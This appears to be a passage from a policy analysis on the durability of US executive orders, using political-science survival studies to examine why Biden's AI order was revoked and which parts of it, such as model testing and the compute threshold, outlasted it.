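Political scientists have studied which executive orders survive. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower 2017) analyzes revocations between 1937 and 2013 using survival analysis, a method also used in medical research to study how long patients live. The data have one entry for each order in each year. A statistical model estimates how different conditions change the risk that a president revokes an order that is still in force. These include conditions fixed at signing, such as the order's length and whether the other party controlled part of Congress, and conditions that change from year to year, such as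 who is president.

In *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, Thrower found that orders presidents issued during conflict with Congress lasted longer, and attributed this to their higher quality and broader consensus. A president who expects resistance may write a more moderate order, which gives a successor less to object to.

Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, repeated the analysis and found that its results depend heavily on choices about the data. The original study had assigned 65 revocations to the wrong president. One 1986 Reagan order, which revoked more than 360 obsolete orders, accounted for about 23 percent of the revocations. Correcting the errors changed little, but adding or removing control variables could turn a positive effect into a negative one. The most reliable predictor of revocation was disagreement between the president who signed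 an order and the president in office at the time.

The two researchers also found that an order had, on average, an 11 percent chance of being revoked during the full presidential term after the one in which it was signed. The chance was about 4.5 percentage points higher when a new president from the opposing party took office, and about three points higher for orders signed while one party held both Congress and the White House.

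They also separated orders with effects that are hard to reverse, such as selling land, moving troops or declassifying documents. These were about 6.6 points less likely to be revoked. A computer classified most of the orders by phrases in their titles, and the researchers read the rest. They therefore did not observe the orders' effects, and assumed that agencies had carried out each one.

In one of their cases, an executive order had an effect that outlasted its revocation. In 2015 President Obama recalled certain military equipment, including tracked armored vehicles, from local police forces, and the Defense Department scrapped much of what came back. Trump revoked Obama's order in 2017, but police forces did not regain the vehicles, because many of them no longer existed.

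Biden's AI order had few effects that revocation could not undo. Companies could not take back the answers they had given BIS in 2024, and the government kept the methods it had developed for testing models. But most of the order consisted of instructions that officials had to keep carrying out. It was signed under divided government, which by Thrower's account should have helped it last. Based on the average figures, it would have had a much better than even chance of surviving the next term, even under an opposing president.

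Those averages are a poor guide to this order because they include thousands of routine documents that no candidate ever mentioned, whereas the Republican platform named this order as a target. New presidents may also have become quicker to revoke their predecessors' orders. George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama nine of Bush's, and Trump 11 of Obama's in 2017. In 2025 Trump cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day. The Congressional Research Service has found that presidents since 2000 have tended to issue more orders in their first weeks.

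### Orders that outlived a change of party

Executive Order 12866 is probably the most important order to have survived changes of president. President Clinton signed it in 1993 to have a White House office review agencies' major rules and their estimates of costs and benefits. Reagan had begun this kind of review in 1981 with an order that Clinton replaced. George W. Bush amended Clinton's order twice, and Obama cancelled those amendments. Biden raised the cost at which a rule needs the fullest analysis from $100 million to $200 million, and Trump reversed that in January 2025. A month later he extended the review to independent agencies.

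The order has lasted more than 30 years because it gives every president control over the agencies, whatever he wants them to do. Biden's AI order gave a successor less reason to keep it, because the reports it required were useful only to an administration that wanted to oversee AI developers.

Obama's 2012 order delegating the DPA's powers has lasted for the same reason. It lets cabinet members use the Act without asking the president each time. Trump kept the delegation when he revoked Biden's instruction to use it on AI developers. He changed it twice in 2026, most recently to let the Interior Department as well as the Energy Department use the Act's energy powers, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

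Trump's first-term AI orders are the closest comparison. In February 2019 he told agencies to prioritize AI research and plan how to regulate AI in their fields. In December 2020 he set principles for the government's use of AI and told agencies to publish lists of their systems. Biden revoked many of Trump's orders but left these two in place. In 2022 Congress also required the lists by statute, so they no longer depended on the order alone.

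Neither of Trump's two orders placed duties on private companies, and neither had become a campaign issue. Both stayed in force, but many agencies neglected the plans and lists they called for. Trump revoked Biden's order after 15 months, but by then agencies had carried out much more of it than they had of Trump's orders in several years.

Even a neglected executive order tends to stay in force if nobody objects to it, because a new president has limited time. Ed Gillespie, an adviser to George W. Bush, said in 2008 that one of Bush's orders would be something "that future presidents have to repeal or live with", according to the Congressional Research Service.

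### Whether Congress could have acted in 2023

Defenders of Biden's decision answer that a statute was not an option. Courtney Radsch wrote in the Brookings assessment that the administration had acted in the "appalling absence of legislation by Congress", but Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought the White House should have worked with Congress first.

Radsch's side has the stronger argument for October 2023, when no bill on frontier models was close to a vote. Waiting for a law would have delayed the safety guidance and testing work, with no assurance that one would pass.

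It is a weaker excuse for the next 14 months, because Congress could move fast on technology when enough members saw a threat to national security. Sponsors introduced the TikTok bill on 5 March 2024, the House passed it eight days later by 352 votes to 65, and Biden signed a version of it on 24 April. Agreement was easier because the bill targeted a foreign owner. A reporting requirement for American companies would have met more resistance, including from members who thought Biden had misused the DPA.

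The bills that committees approved in 2024 left out the compulsory reports, so the realistic alternative to the order was a narrower statute. Such a law would have made the AI Safety Institute more secure but left the reporting duty just as vulnerable to revocation in January 2025.

An order does not rule out a statute. The Congressional Research Service observes that an order can encourage Congress to take up a subject. Biden could impose the reporting requirements first and then ask Congress to make them permanent, and he called for legislation at the signing. The effort failed, partly because opponents tied every bill to his order, but he could reasonably have accepted that risk of acting alone in 2023.

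### What lasted without a statute

Brad Carson, in comments to Axios, and Alexandra Reeve Givens both thought the agencies' work would outlast the order. Brookings likewise thought the order's principles might outlast a repeal. On this view, how long the order stayed in force matters less than the people, methods and ideas it left behind.

Parts of the order survived its revocation. The government still tests frontier models through the AI Safety Institute's successor, and agencies still have chief AI officers. The order's compute threshold of 10^26 operations has been even more durable, because it also appears in state laws, which Trump could not change by revoking the order. State legislators might have chosen a compute threshold anyway, but they almost certainly took the exact figure from Biden's order.

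*Persistent unilateral action* helps to explain the pattern with a formal model in which a president acts alone for a group too weak to win in Congress. If the action strengthens the group, opposition softens and the policy can last. By October 2024 a broad coalition, including the largest AI developers, was lobbying for the AI Safety Institute. No comparable coalition formed to support compulsory reporting, because the companies had accepted it without asking for it and the public could not see what it produced.

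That difference is also the weakness in Carson's argument. The reporting duty was the only part of the order that could compel developers who preferred not to cooperate, and it left no institution behind. Testing returned under another name in 2026, but the government could not recover the training reports it had missed in the meantime.

### Legal form or politics

Another reply is that the order was revoked for political reasons. Thierer came closest to this view when he complained that Biden had politicized AI, and the order's provisions on equity and immigration gave its opponents more to attack. Lowande and Poznansky give a general reason to take this view seriously, which is that presidents gain from revoking an opponent's order even when nothing changes in practice, because supporters notice. Reagan, for example, got favorable publicity for a 1986 order cancelling documents that no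 longer mattered.

Biden's last two technology orders, on data centers and cybersecurity, support the point. Both were executive orders, like Order 14110, yet Trump revoked neither on his first day. He amended the cybersecurity order in June 2025 and kept much of it. In July he revoked the data center order and replaced it with one that also aimed to speed up construction. Trump could keep, amend or revoke each order because it was an executive order, but its legal form did not determine which he chose.

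A narrower order might therefore have escaped the list of 20 January. The compulsory reports would have been less likely to survive for long, because critics had attacked them from the start for reasons unrelated to equity or immigration. Trump's officials later revived model testing and DNA screening under his own orders, but as of December 2026 they had not revived the reports.
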